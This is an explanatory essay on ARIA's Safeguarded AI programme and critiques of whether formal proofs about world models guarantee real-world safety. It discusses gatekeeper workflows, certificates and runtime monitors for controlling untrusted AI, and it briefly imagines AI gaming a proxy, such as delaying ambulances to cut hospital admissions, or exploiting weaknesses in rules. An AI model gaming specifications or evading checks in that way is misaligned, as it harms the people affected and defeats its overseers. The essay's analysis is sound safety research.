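# Can formal models be grounded in reality? Critiques of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the replies

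## The Safeguarded AI programme and its claim about the real world

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs research it thinks would not happen without it. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, the web page for the first call for proposals in 2024, promised quantitative safety guarantees for AI of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The Next Web (2024) credited the idea for the programme to its first director, David Dalrymple ("davidad"), a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and had worked at Twitter. He has since become the programme's technical advisor, and ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the agency has changed its plans under a new director, Nora Ammann. The dispute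 over formal models and reality began with the original design.

Dalrymple (2024) set out that design in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis first published in February 2024 and revised after public comment. He began by criticising current testing methods. In a typical evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to an AI model, sample its answers, and approve release if the share of unsafe answers falls below some threshold. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Both methods can reveal dangers, but they give little reason to believe that none exist, because the public will try prompts outside the test set and build software that calls the model repeatedly in ways nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a probabilistic guarantee covering an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. A finite set of tests cannot establish such a guarantee without further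 assumptions. A mathematical proof can, but only about mathematical objects, so the programme needed a mathematical description of the world.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) named the wider family of approaches to which the programme belongs "guaranteed safe AI", or GS AI. Each approach has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically which states the AI's surroundings can be in and how they change, including in response to the AI. The safety specification states, in the model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification relative to the model.

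The programme includes a world model because most harms are effects of an AI's outputs on the world. Without one, a verifier can check only how the outputs depend on the inputs, for instance that a slightly altered photograph still gets the same label. Checking whether an AI's actions would lead to an injury or a blackout requires some account of how those actions affect the world.

An appendix to the paper makes this exact. A policy π (the AI) takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over next actions. A world model is a function

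m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

which takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, such as the probability of a blackout within a year. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

Every object in this definition is mathematical. The paper connects these objects to reality through a condition stated in ordinary prose. The model should cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, should err towards allowing too many effects rather than too few. The verifier cannot check this condition because it takes the model m as given. But Dalrymple and his co-authors never asked for a complete model of the world. They wrote that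 how much detail a model needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will operate.

They also graded possible world models by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
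| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple chose levels 2 to 4 for ARIA's programme. On a second scale, which grades verifiers from 0 to 10, he aimed for levels 7 to 9. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 7 is much weaker. It is an estimate that would become correct given unlimited computing time, with no figure for its current error. Dalrymple and colleagues put the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8. The word "guarantee" therefore covered a range of mathematical strengths, even apart from questions about the real world.

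### The gatekeeper workflow

The 2024 design centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a particular application. One of the agency's standard examples was balancing an electricity grid, where the workflow would run roughly as follows.

1. Build a model. Grid engineers work with frontier AI models fine-tuned for the purpose. These extract figures from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and propose pieces of mathematics to represent the grid. People discuss and correct the proposals, much as programmers review changes to code.
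2. Write a specification. The people affected settle how much risk they will accept, and the engineers express the answer in the model's variables, for example as a ceiling on the probability of a blackout.
3. Search for a proof. Further training turns one copy of a frontier model into a controller for the grid, a neural network built to be comparatively easy to verify. Another copy looks for a proof that the controller respects the ceiling.
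4. Check the certificate. The search produces a proof certificate, meaning evidence that a small, trusted program can check without trusting whoever produced it. If the check fails, the software returns a counterexample or an error message, and training continues.
5. Deploy. The controller goes to work with a backup policy behind it, one that performs less well but has stronger guarantees, ready to take over if verification fails. A runtime monitor compares incoming data with the model.

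A typical certificate would establish that if A is true of some part of the system at time t₀, then the probability that B is true at time t₁ lies between two stated limits.

The design is appealing because of steps 3 and 4. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a powerful, untrustworthy AI can search for them, and the checker will reject any invalid ones. Steps 1 and 2 have no equivalent safeguard. A program of a few hundred lines cannot check whether a demand curve is right or whether "blackout" is sensibly defined, so these steps depend on people.

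Dalrymple divided the work into three Technical Areas and gave each one a sceptical claim to challenge. (These are the 2024 numbers; ARIA later renumbered the areas.) TA1, "Scaffolding", was to supply the modelling language, the proof checker and the tools around them, and to challenge the sceptical claim about the real world. TA2, "Machine Learning", was to supply the fine-tuned AI and challenge the claim that a provably safe system could never compete economically. ARIA earmarked £18 million for a single non-profit body to do the TA2 work in its funding notice, *Safeguarded AI*. TA3, "Applications", was to challenge the claim that nobody would adopt such a system.

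### Ground truth and the root of trust

To answer the claim that no formal specification can capture real-world safety, Dalrymple proposed to demonstrate a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use to write models and specifications of power grids, epidemics or research plans. The models would be connected, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model would change demand in the grid model.

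According to the thesis's central sentence on how such models relate to reality, teams of humans must audit a model before it can count as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might happen where the AI operates and serve as "a root of trust" for the system's certification. In computer security, a root of trust is the component that all the others rely on and none of them checks.

Dalrymple's wording is narrower than his critics sometimes assume. He put "ground truth" in quotation marks himself and applied it to the *bounds* of what might occur, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of what will occur. He required the audit but did not argue that passing it makes a model true. Still, if the auditors overlook something that can happen on the grid, the certificate will be worthless in that case, even if every later step goes perfectly. The promised demonstration would not establish that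 the models are accurate either, since a tool that lets experts write specifications shows only that specifications can exist.

Dalrymple concluded from the need for auditors that the modelling language must be understandable to people and have formal semantics, which are rules that give every expression an exact mathematical meaning. "Demand rises in cold weather" means different things to different engineers. In a language with formal semantics, the author has to specify the variables, the values they can take (the state space) and the rule by which they change (the dynamics), so the statement has the same meaning for a reader and a proof checker.

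The thesis gives an example specification that caps the probability of an AI controller harming someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. The formula uses a predicate called "Injured", which the modellers would define in the same language as the rest of the model. Formal semantics determines what follows from that definition, but not whether it picks out the people a doctor would call injured.

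### Why the programme wanted a meta-ontology

Earlier AI researchers had tried to write down knowledge of the world by hand, and their record gave Dalrymple a reason to avoid doing the same. He distinguished an ontology from a meta-ontology. An ontology lists the kinds of things that exist, such as substations, cables, patients and viruses, and the relations they can have. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people can write many such lists. His two examples are ordinary differential equations and the Semantic Web, a set of standards for describing data as linked statements. Ordinary differential equations have no built-in concept of a substation, but anyone can introduce a variable for a substation's voltage and write an equation for how it changes.

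Dalrymple cited in support "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power had repeatedly beaten systems with researchers' own knowledge built in. Dalrymple quoted his advice to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". For the programme, this meant that ARIA should fund a language and leave the content to AI "copilots" working under human experts.

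Any single framework limits what its users can express. For example, ordinary differential equations alone cannot describe a transformer that fails at random. The thesis therefore lists many existing formalisms that the new language should unify, including stochastic differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets (diagrams of how tokens move through a process) and probabilistic programs.

This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody can write a model of the world by hand, because nobody would have to. But Sutton's essay supports only half of the plan. He argued that the outside world is endlessly complex and that machines should discover that complexity for themselves. Dalrymple added the requirement that people then read and approve what the machines found, and endless complexity makes that harder.

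### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

The language also had to represent two kinds of uncertainty that the thesis distinguishes. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed in probabilities. For example, a commuter whose bus runs late about one morning in ten can estimate the chance of missing a train. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, comes with no single probability. If the same commuter hears that bus drivers may strike tomorrow, they may have no basis for estimating how likely that is. They don't need an estimate if they leave early enough to walk to the station, because that plan works whether or not the drivers strike.

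Dalrymple wanted both kinds in one mathematical structure. His reason was that some sets of possibilities come with no probability measure at all, and that to impose one would be to claim knowledge nobody has. This is why the world model in the GS AI definition returns a set of distributions and not just one. The guarantee must hold for every member of the set:

for all P in the set, P(harm) ≤ ε

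Suppose that a grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout this month if its undersea cable works, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the cable is cut. Engineers can estimate both figures from records of demand and equipment failure, but they cannot estimate the chance of sabotage. A model that treats the cable as a Knightian unknown supports a guarantee that the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000, however likely sabotage is. The guarantee does not cover events that the modellers left out, such as an attack on the control room.

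### Limits on the first applications

Critics often pass over the conditions that the thesis set for its own demonstrations. A suitable application should be "known in principle". Dalrymple wrote that its main difficulty should be something like "there's just a lot of moving parts", rather than scientists' lack of a solid shared understanding of the subject or the difficulty of measuring the relevant quantities. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in starting conditions do not dominate the result.

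Other conditions were more practical. The problem should come in sizes from trivial to currently impossible, so that teams could measure progress. Unreliability should be the reason AI is not yet used in the field. There should be an existing method to compare against, a plan for dealing with biased data, and a potential benefit of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

These conditions exclude many of the hardest cases. The objection that nobody can model a whole society does not apply to a demonstration on a pharmaceutical supply chain. But Dalrymple said only that areas suitable for an *early* demonstration would "likely" meet the conditions. His list of areas under consideration included weather prediction, the textbook case of sensitivity to starting conditions, along with epidemics and research and development planning.

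The long-term aim went well beyond the demonstrations. Dalrymple hoped to persuade the world that AI used only inside systems with quantitative guarantees could, in under 15 years, defend humanity against "rogue AIs" well enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But a hostile AI has no reason to stay within domains that are known and predictable in principle, so evidence for the thesis's modest claim about its demonstrations is only weak evidence for this much larger one.

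### The stronger claims of Tegmark and Omohundro

Critics often attack the ARIA thesis together with an earlier and bolder paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which called its proposal "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The two are easy to link because Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the GS AI paper, which lists their proposal and Dalrymple's as central examples of the approach. But the ARIA thesis and *Provably safe systems* make different claims.

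Tegmark and Omohundro differed from Dalrymple first in what they thought people could model. They wrote that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", while Dalrymple asked for audited bounds on the aspects of the world that matter to one task.

They also meant something stronger by proof. In a talk in December 2023, Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, explained that "provable" meant harm being impossible under the laws of physics, as opposed to persuading some judge. Dalrymple's standard was an upper limit on a probability, relative to a model. (Tegmark did allow a fallback in the same talk, when he argued that the law should ban AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least".)

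Tegmark and Omohundro imagined a world of provably compliant hardware, in which computer chips run only programs that have a proof of safety, and drones and laboratory machines also need one before they act. They expected the powerful AI systems in that world to be ordinary verified software, built by extracting knowledge from neural networks and rewriting it as code. The ARIA design kept the neural networks and tried to make them easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues took no position on how the AI inside the system was made.

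The "only path" claim rests on an argument from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so according to the argument, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. But a missing proof shows only that the axioms *permit* a violation, and the real device may be more constrained than its axioms. It may also be less constrained, in which case it could violate a property that has been proved. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the axioms describe the hardware.

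Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open research problems included how to bound the error when engineers treat a physical object as a computation, and how to build sensors whose readings can be trusted. Asked whether the work was premature while nobody could formalise "Don't harm humans", they replied that meeting easily specified goals, such as keeping intruders out of computers, would already bring large gains.

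The GS AI paper falls between the two. Its abstract argues that the approach is necessary, but its discussion concedes that GS AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees and recommends a portfolio of methods. It treats world models derived from physics as one "very ambitious" option. A footnote adds that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure and cannot deduce from physical law. This limit applies to Tegmark's standard of proof in particular.

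## The argument that a formal proof only moves the problem

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI accept that the verifier takes the world model as given. The most common objection starts from this point and concludes that a formal proof only moves the problem to the world model.

1. A proof shows that every course of events the model allows meets the specification.
2. The result carries over to the world only if every real course of events matches one that the model allows.
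3. Nobody can prove that match. It rests on measurement and judgement.
4. The match was the hard part of safety all along.

Therefore, they conclude, the proof has gained little.

A little arithmetic shows where this argument is open to dispute. Suppose a verifier has proved that the chance of harm is at most ε under every probability distribution the model allows. Engineers think there is a chance δ that the real distribution is not among them. The most they can then claim is

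chance of harm ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ

The proof supplies ε but does not constrain δ, which reflects the model–world gap (any difference between what the model allows and what can happen in reality).

Suppose, using invented figures, that δ is 1 in 100 and that, in the worst case, every mismatch ends in harm. If an unverified controller would also cause harm 1 time in 20 in situations the model describes well, the total risk is about 6%, and a proof with a tiny ε cuts it to about 1%. But if the unverified controller would fail only 1 time in 1,000 in those situations, the proof cuts the risk from 1.1% to 1%, which is hardly worth the effort. So whether matching the model to reality was always the hard part depends on the relative size of the two risks, which logic alone cannot settle. In practice it may be impossible to estimate δ honestly, since it covers events nobody has thought of.

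### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson made this argument at length in his August 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He started from the premise that mathematical proofs work on systems of symbols, not on the world. From this he concluded, as his Limitation 1, that researchers will not obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he argued, they will get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

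Dickson's main evidence came from self-driving cars. They rely heavily on AI, lives depend on them, and companies have spent millions on making them safe, so if anyone had proofs about the physical world, these companies should. Their engineers do use formal verification, but they apply it to models inside the car's software. Noisy sensors and machine-learned perception lie between those models and the road, and no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He made a similar point about the software that landed a rover on Mars. He also argued that a proof that a drone could never crash would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, examples would come easily to mind.

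Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, conceded in reply that how rarely formal methods are used is some evidence of big obstacles, but he expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce soon. He may well be right, but that would reduce ε, and Dickson was mostly concerned with δ.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, put the objection more briefly in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that any formal method has to connect four levels, with a gap between each level and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He said of the plan to prove an AI safe relative to a world model and a specification that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Its proponents would still have to convince him that the model matched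 the world well enough. He would rather they spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing the outcomes they fear and arguing why each would or would not happen.

In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research, and that he was objecting to papers that over-claim.

### Whether anyone promised a zero failure rate

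Dickson overstated his opponents' position in one respect when he wrote that most advocates of the approach believe in proofs that can effectively guarantee "failure rates of 0%". Agustín Martínez Suñe objected in a comment that in both the GS AI paper and Dalrymple's thesis, the specification can cap the probability of harm, and that the paper also allows verifiers weaker than a formal proof. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper who now directs ARIA's programme, made the same correction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), where she called the choice between total certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy. Her example of something in between was a proof that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates.

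Dickson replied, correctly, that Tegmark and Omohundro write as if they want certainty. He added that guarding against the threats people care about most would require near-certainty anyway, because adversaries look for the exceptions. A proof that a DNA synthesis machine has only a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would reassure few people. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take almost as much modelling as one with 100%, and invited counterexamples.

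Electricity grid operators already live with some risk of blackouts, so a reliable upper limit on that risk of 1 in 1,000 per month would be useful to them. Accepting a looser limit can also save modelling work. For example, engineers who assume that an undersea cable will fail do not have to estimate the chance of sabotage. Dickson's point about adversaries is stronger where a single failure could be catastrophic.

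However, the correction does not address Limitation 1, because a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 depends on the world model just as much as a ceiling of zero does.

### The moonrise at Thule

The argument is much older than AI safety. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar was actually detecting its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which its designers had not considered.

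In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a conference on accidental nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proving the warning software correct would not have prevented the false alarm set off by the moon. The designers' model of the world did not include the moon, so a specification written in the terms of that model would have omitted it too.

Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and the model in between. Logicians have a mature theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model, but he wrote that there was no theory at all of how the model relates to the world. Program verification covers only the left side of the diagram. It compares a program, which gives the steps for doing something, with a specification, which describes the result, and both use the terms of the same model. He thought computer scientists should call this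 "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same limit, because they also run inside a model.

He also showed that a program can provably meet its specification and still not do what its author wanted. In his example, the specification requires a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that a program meets it, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof was valid, but the author forgot to rule out the trivial answer. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the formal specification rules out and what people want ruled out.

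Smith saw some use in such proofs. He wrote that trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model and often reveals simple bugs, including bugs like the one in the factoring program. But working through a proof gives an engineer no particular reason to think of something the model leaves out, such as the moon.

### The quarrel over program verification

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that verification "is not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance. An earlier attack by De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had been largely sociological. They argued that mathematicians read and test one another's proofs, but that nobody does this for long, dull proofs about programs. Fetzer argued from the nature of computers. He held that people can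 prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but that a program running on a machine is part of a physical chain of causes, which people can know about only through experience.

This caused an uproar among computer scientists. Ladkin (2019) wrote one of the replies decades later in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the unqualified claim that verification is impossible, but it also supports Smith, because it shows that a proof can be worthless if the specification is bad.

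The logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He accused many of those involved of a "Fallacy of Identification", by which he meant confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents. He then separated two questions that they had treated as one.

Barwise separated two questions. The first is whether a machine carries out the intended algorithm. He thought models of computers were "in above average shape" for answering this, because people build computers and understand them well. The second is whether the algorithm does the right thing in its surroundings, with real users. He was much more pessimistic about this, because the model would have to cover what users believe and want, and situations nobody foresaw. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Anyone building a GS AI world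 model has to answer the second question, and Barwise's pessimism about it is close to the critics' claim that matching the model to the world was always the hard part.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft response to Fetzer by one of the founders of AI research, described how a proof could nevertheless reach into the world. He imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. Its "illocutionary" specification relates its inputs to its outputs: for example, it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this is a purely mathematical question. Its "perlocutionary" specification is that the planes land safely, which depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. If engineers have a mathematical theory of those things, they may be able to prove that

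theory of the world + illocutionary specification ⇒ perlocutionary specification

Guaranteed safe AI has the same structure, with the world model as the theory. John McCarthy considered verification "just another branch of applied mathematics", with the same philosophical problems as any other branch. Fetzer later wrote, in an online exchange, that he had consistently accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. By then the two men disagreed more about how much a proof is worth than about what it can establish.

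Lawrence Paulson, who works on verification himself, argued in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's reasoning refutes only the view that verification lets people abandon testing altogether. He pointed out that all models simplify, and that Newton's laws were still accurate enough to land people on the moon. But McCarthy's draft comes close to the view Fetzer attacked, since it gives the goal of program verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases.

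### Ammann's reply

Ammann agreed with most of the argument, including that the guarantees concern a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. Her technical answer was to make the model cautious, so that it allows for more than can really happen. This makes it easier to match the model to the world, but somebody still has to judge whether the model is cautious enough.

She resisted the conclusion. She wrote that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. It was not clear to her that GS AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do. Its assumptions are also written down in models that people can read, correct and improve together. She was arguing only that the approach deserves serious investment.

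This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the approach merely because it has assumptions. It is a weaker answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because threat modelling also involves writing assumptions down. But a proof checker also tests whether the written assumptions are *sufficient*, so it rejects a proof that depends on a missing premise. A threat model in ordinary prose may rely on such a premise without anyone noticing.

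Even so, a formal model does not make every assumption visible. A formal version of the Thule system would have contained a list of things that reflect radar, and the moon would have been missing from it. Reviewers would have had to notice the omission themselves, because the model would have had no line saying "the moon does not reflect radar" for them to question.

A commenter on Ammann's reply who works on GS AI defended the approach differently. This commenter mostly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds's talk but thought that guarantees on each component, and on the connections between components, would confine error to the model–world gap and the specification gap, so engineers would at least know where to look. The commenter also believed that ARIA's modelling work could narrow the specification gap far enough, and that the conceptual problems there were easier than those of AI alignment or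 control. This judgement is informed, but the commenter gave no measurements to support it.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He complained in the same discussion that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains to show that GS AI is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI to show that it matters. He called GS AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. Another commenter thought this was unfair, since the GS AI paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests.

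Accident records give the critics some support. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, meaning that the software meets its specification but the specification is wrong. If AI systems followed the same pattern, proving that they meet their specifications would prevent few accidents. But Leveson was describing software in general, most of which programmers write line by line. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour that way, and a network may fail even in situations its designers foresaw. If so, a proof could remove a larger share of the risk than it could in ordinary software.

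### Moving, exposing and shrinking a gap

Much of this dispute conflates three things a proof might do to the gap between the model and the world. It might *move* the gap, so that people who used to wonder whether the AI was safe now wonder just as much whether the model is right. It might *expose* the gap by making assumptions explicit, so that people can find the faults in them. Or it might *shrink* the gap, so that fewer real events fall outside the model.

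Two engineers argued over a version of this on the mailing list where Ladkin had posted. Jones (2019), in *Fetzer*, held that verification amounts to writing two programs and checking that they agree. People choose one as the specification and then treat it as correct because it is the specification. On this view, verification only moves the doubt from the program to the specification. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, answered that a specification should be much shorter than the program and written in a language designed with safety in mind, so it should contain far fewer errors.

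Crocker's argument is plausible for ordinary software but harder to apply to world models. A model of an electricity grid has to describe power stations, lines, weather and demand, so it could easily be longer and more complicated than the controller whose safety it is supposed to establish.

Each possibility needs different evidence. To find out whether formal modelling merely moves the problem, researchers could give two teams the same budget, have one do direct threat modelling and the other build a formal model, and compare the dangers each team missed. Neither Hatfield-Dodds nor Ammann cited such a comparison. To show that formal models expose errors, researchers could plant mistakes and omissions in them and count how many the reviewers found. Smith's remark that attempted proofs reveal bugs is encouraging, but it was based on general experience, without a count. To show that modelling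 shrinks the problem, researchers would need a record of real events, gathered after the modellers had finished, in which surprises became rarer as they revised the model.

### Gödel's theorem and the choice of axioms

Omohundro went further than Ammann and argued that formal proof is unavoidable. In the discussion under Dickson's post, he returned to an argument from *Provably safe systems* that relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, and said that a formal proof exists for any safety property that "actually holds for a system".

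But a safe system can still lack a proof if the axioms leave out a fact that keeps it safe. Suppose pilots at some airport always obey the control tower, but the axioms leave open whether they do. Then "planes never collide on the runway" may be true of that airport and have no proof.

A valid proof can have a false conclusion if its axioms are false. Imagine a warning station with two axioms: every distant radar echo comes from a missile, and the alarm sounds only when there is a distant echo. It follows that if the alarm sounds, a missile is coming. The proof is valid, but the first axiom is false, because radar can also pick up echoes from the moon, as it did at Thule. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that whatever follows from the axioms can be proved, but not that the axioms are true of the world.

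In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro made his case without relying on the theorem. He wrote that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that increasingly powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses. That is a reasonable engineering judgement and a reason to want good axioms, but it does not provide a way to get them.

### Whether physics can supply the axioms

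Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that physics already has such a set, citing a paper by the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim covers energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. It excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe.

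One commenter offered to bet against this at high odds, expecting some everyday phenomenon to depend on physics nobody yet understands. Another sided with Omohundro, arguing that a magical computer running the known laws without approximations would calculate the correct freezing point of water. Real computers are nowhere near that. The commenter roughly estimated that supercomputers in 2024 could work up from quarks to about two nucleons (protons and neutrons), and an oxygen nucleus has sixteen.

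The sceptic replied that scientists therefore rely on approximations tailored to each problem and fitted to observations. A brilliant physicist who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would not know that enough pressure produces a form of ice called Ice VII. The defender of the water calculation did not dispute the consequences for AI safety and said the sceptic was probably right about formal verification. A third participant noted that Carroll's thesis is compatible with the need for approximations.

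Even if Carroll is right, his claim does little to support Omohundro's argument. A certificate for a power grid would use axioms about line capacities and evening demand, and nobody derives those from quantum field theory.

Omohundro correctly pointed out that proofs do not always require a full simulation. For example, the total energy of an ideal spring stays constant, which limits its motion arbitrarily far into the future. But he acknowledged that physicists cannot yet formally justify some of the steps between their theories, such as the assumption of "molecular chaos", that the velocities of gas molecules are uncorrelated before they collide. He proposed adding such assumptions as axioms, as physicists do, while watching for adversaries able to violate them. This concedes the critics' point that at least some of the axioms rest on evidence and judgement.

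His more practical suggestion was to start from the rules that engineers already use. People cross some five million bridges, and collapses are rare. Engineers could write their design rules in a proof language such as Lean, and an AI that designed a bridge could supply a proof that the design follows them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or a human expert.

The sceptic from the physics exchange answered that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses, and the sceptic expected this to be easy. If so, handing the search to an untrusted AI could widen the model–world gap, because rules that were adequate for honest designers would no longer be enough. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful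 adversaries. He wanted proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. For a bridge, that would require a model of everything such an attacker could do to it, and engineers would have to judge whether the model was complete.

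## What ties a variable in the model to the thing it names

Even with well-chosen axioms, a certificate is about symbols, and somebody has to connect those symbols to people, cars and power lines. In the 2024 thesis's example, Dalrymple treated "Injured" as a predicate on the state space, which means that its definition picks out a set of model states. Imagine a traffic model whose state s records where everyone is and how hard anything is pressing on them. Its authors might write, with an invented threshold,

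Injured(p) = { s : the force on person p in state s exceeds 2,000 newtons }

A proof checker uses a variable's definition and ignores its name. If the modellers replaced "Injured" with "Q17" throughout, every proof would still pass.

### Three links behind one word

People who rely on the certificate need more than that. Formal semantics exactly defines the mathematical meaning of "Injured", which is the set of states above, but the word also has a meaning for human readers. A doctor who reads that nobody will be "Injured" probably assumes that this rules out breathing smoke from a battery fire, or a frail person breaking a hip after a gentle knock, but the definition covers neither. The variables also have to be linked to data, because something has to determine which ones the controller treats as true while the system is running. A car can't directly measure the force on every pedestrian,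 so it has to rely on sensors such as cameras and radar.

Any of these links can fail even if the others work. Engineers and doctors might agree on what counts as a person on a crossing, but the camera might still miss someone in a dark coat. Or the sensors might measure every force perfectly, but the threshold might be medically wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that "harm" is a vague predicate, because people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed. Modellers can often find a proxy that is easier to measure, such as admission to hospital within a day. But they also warned of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Admissions may track injuries well in normal traffic, but an AI that optimised for low admissions could also achieve them by delaying ambulances.

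Some predicates describe things that no sensor can measure directly, so the model has to calculate them. The thesis's specification depends on what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that modellers might even define harm by how a group of wise people *would* judge an outcome.

Not every variable needs its own sensor, though. In the traffic model, the controller could read positions and speeds, and the model could calculate from these who would be injured. Engineers would fit the collision part of the model to accident records, and the cameras would only have to measure positions accurately.

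This still leaves several steps between a person and a number. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes them for a system with learned perception. A sensor turns the true state into a reading, such as an image. A neural network turns the reading into an estimate of the state, and a controller turns the estimate into a command, which changes the true state. The safety specification is about the true state, but the controller receives only the estimate.

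### The ontology identification problem

This is harder if a machine learns the world model without human-written variables. A network trained to predict traffic video might store what it has learned in millions of numbers, none of them labelled "person". The ontology identification problem is to find which parts of a learned model correspond to the things people care about.

The model may have no single part that corresponds to a person. Or researchers may find a part that becomes active whenever a person appears in their test videos but actually tracks upright moving shapes. That part would respond to someone walking but miss someone lying in the road. More test videos help only if they include a case that distinguishes people from upright moving shapes, and researchers may not think of one.

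A specification written in terms of the wrong part would be formally precise but would protect the wrong thing. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a trained black-box simulator as the world model. A version of it also arises in Dalrymple and colleagues' discussion of chatbots. One could require a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from an AI, which they concede is difficult for black-box models.

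### Whether human-written variables avoid the problem

ARIA originally planned for people to write the variables, or at least approve them. Nobody then has to search a network for the concept of a person, because the modellers have already declared a variable for it. The controller can also stay a black box, because a verifier has to know how the controller's commands affect the named variables, but not what the controller's internal numbers represent.

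However, the values of the named variables still have to be computed from raw data, and for a camera a neural network usually does this. Its developers may call one of its outputs "person", but the label doesn't guarantee that the output tracks people. The same problem can occur inside the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues graded specifications from 0 to 7, and at level 4 the top layer is logic and the neural components beneath it represent "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". "Person" in such a formula means whatever the network responds to, even though the formula looks like human-written logic.

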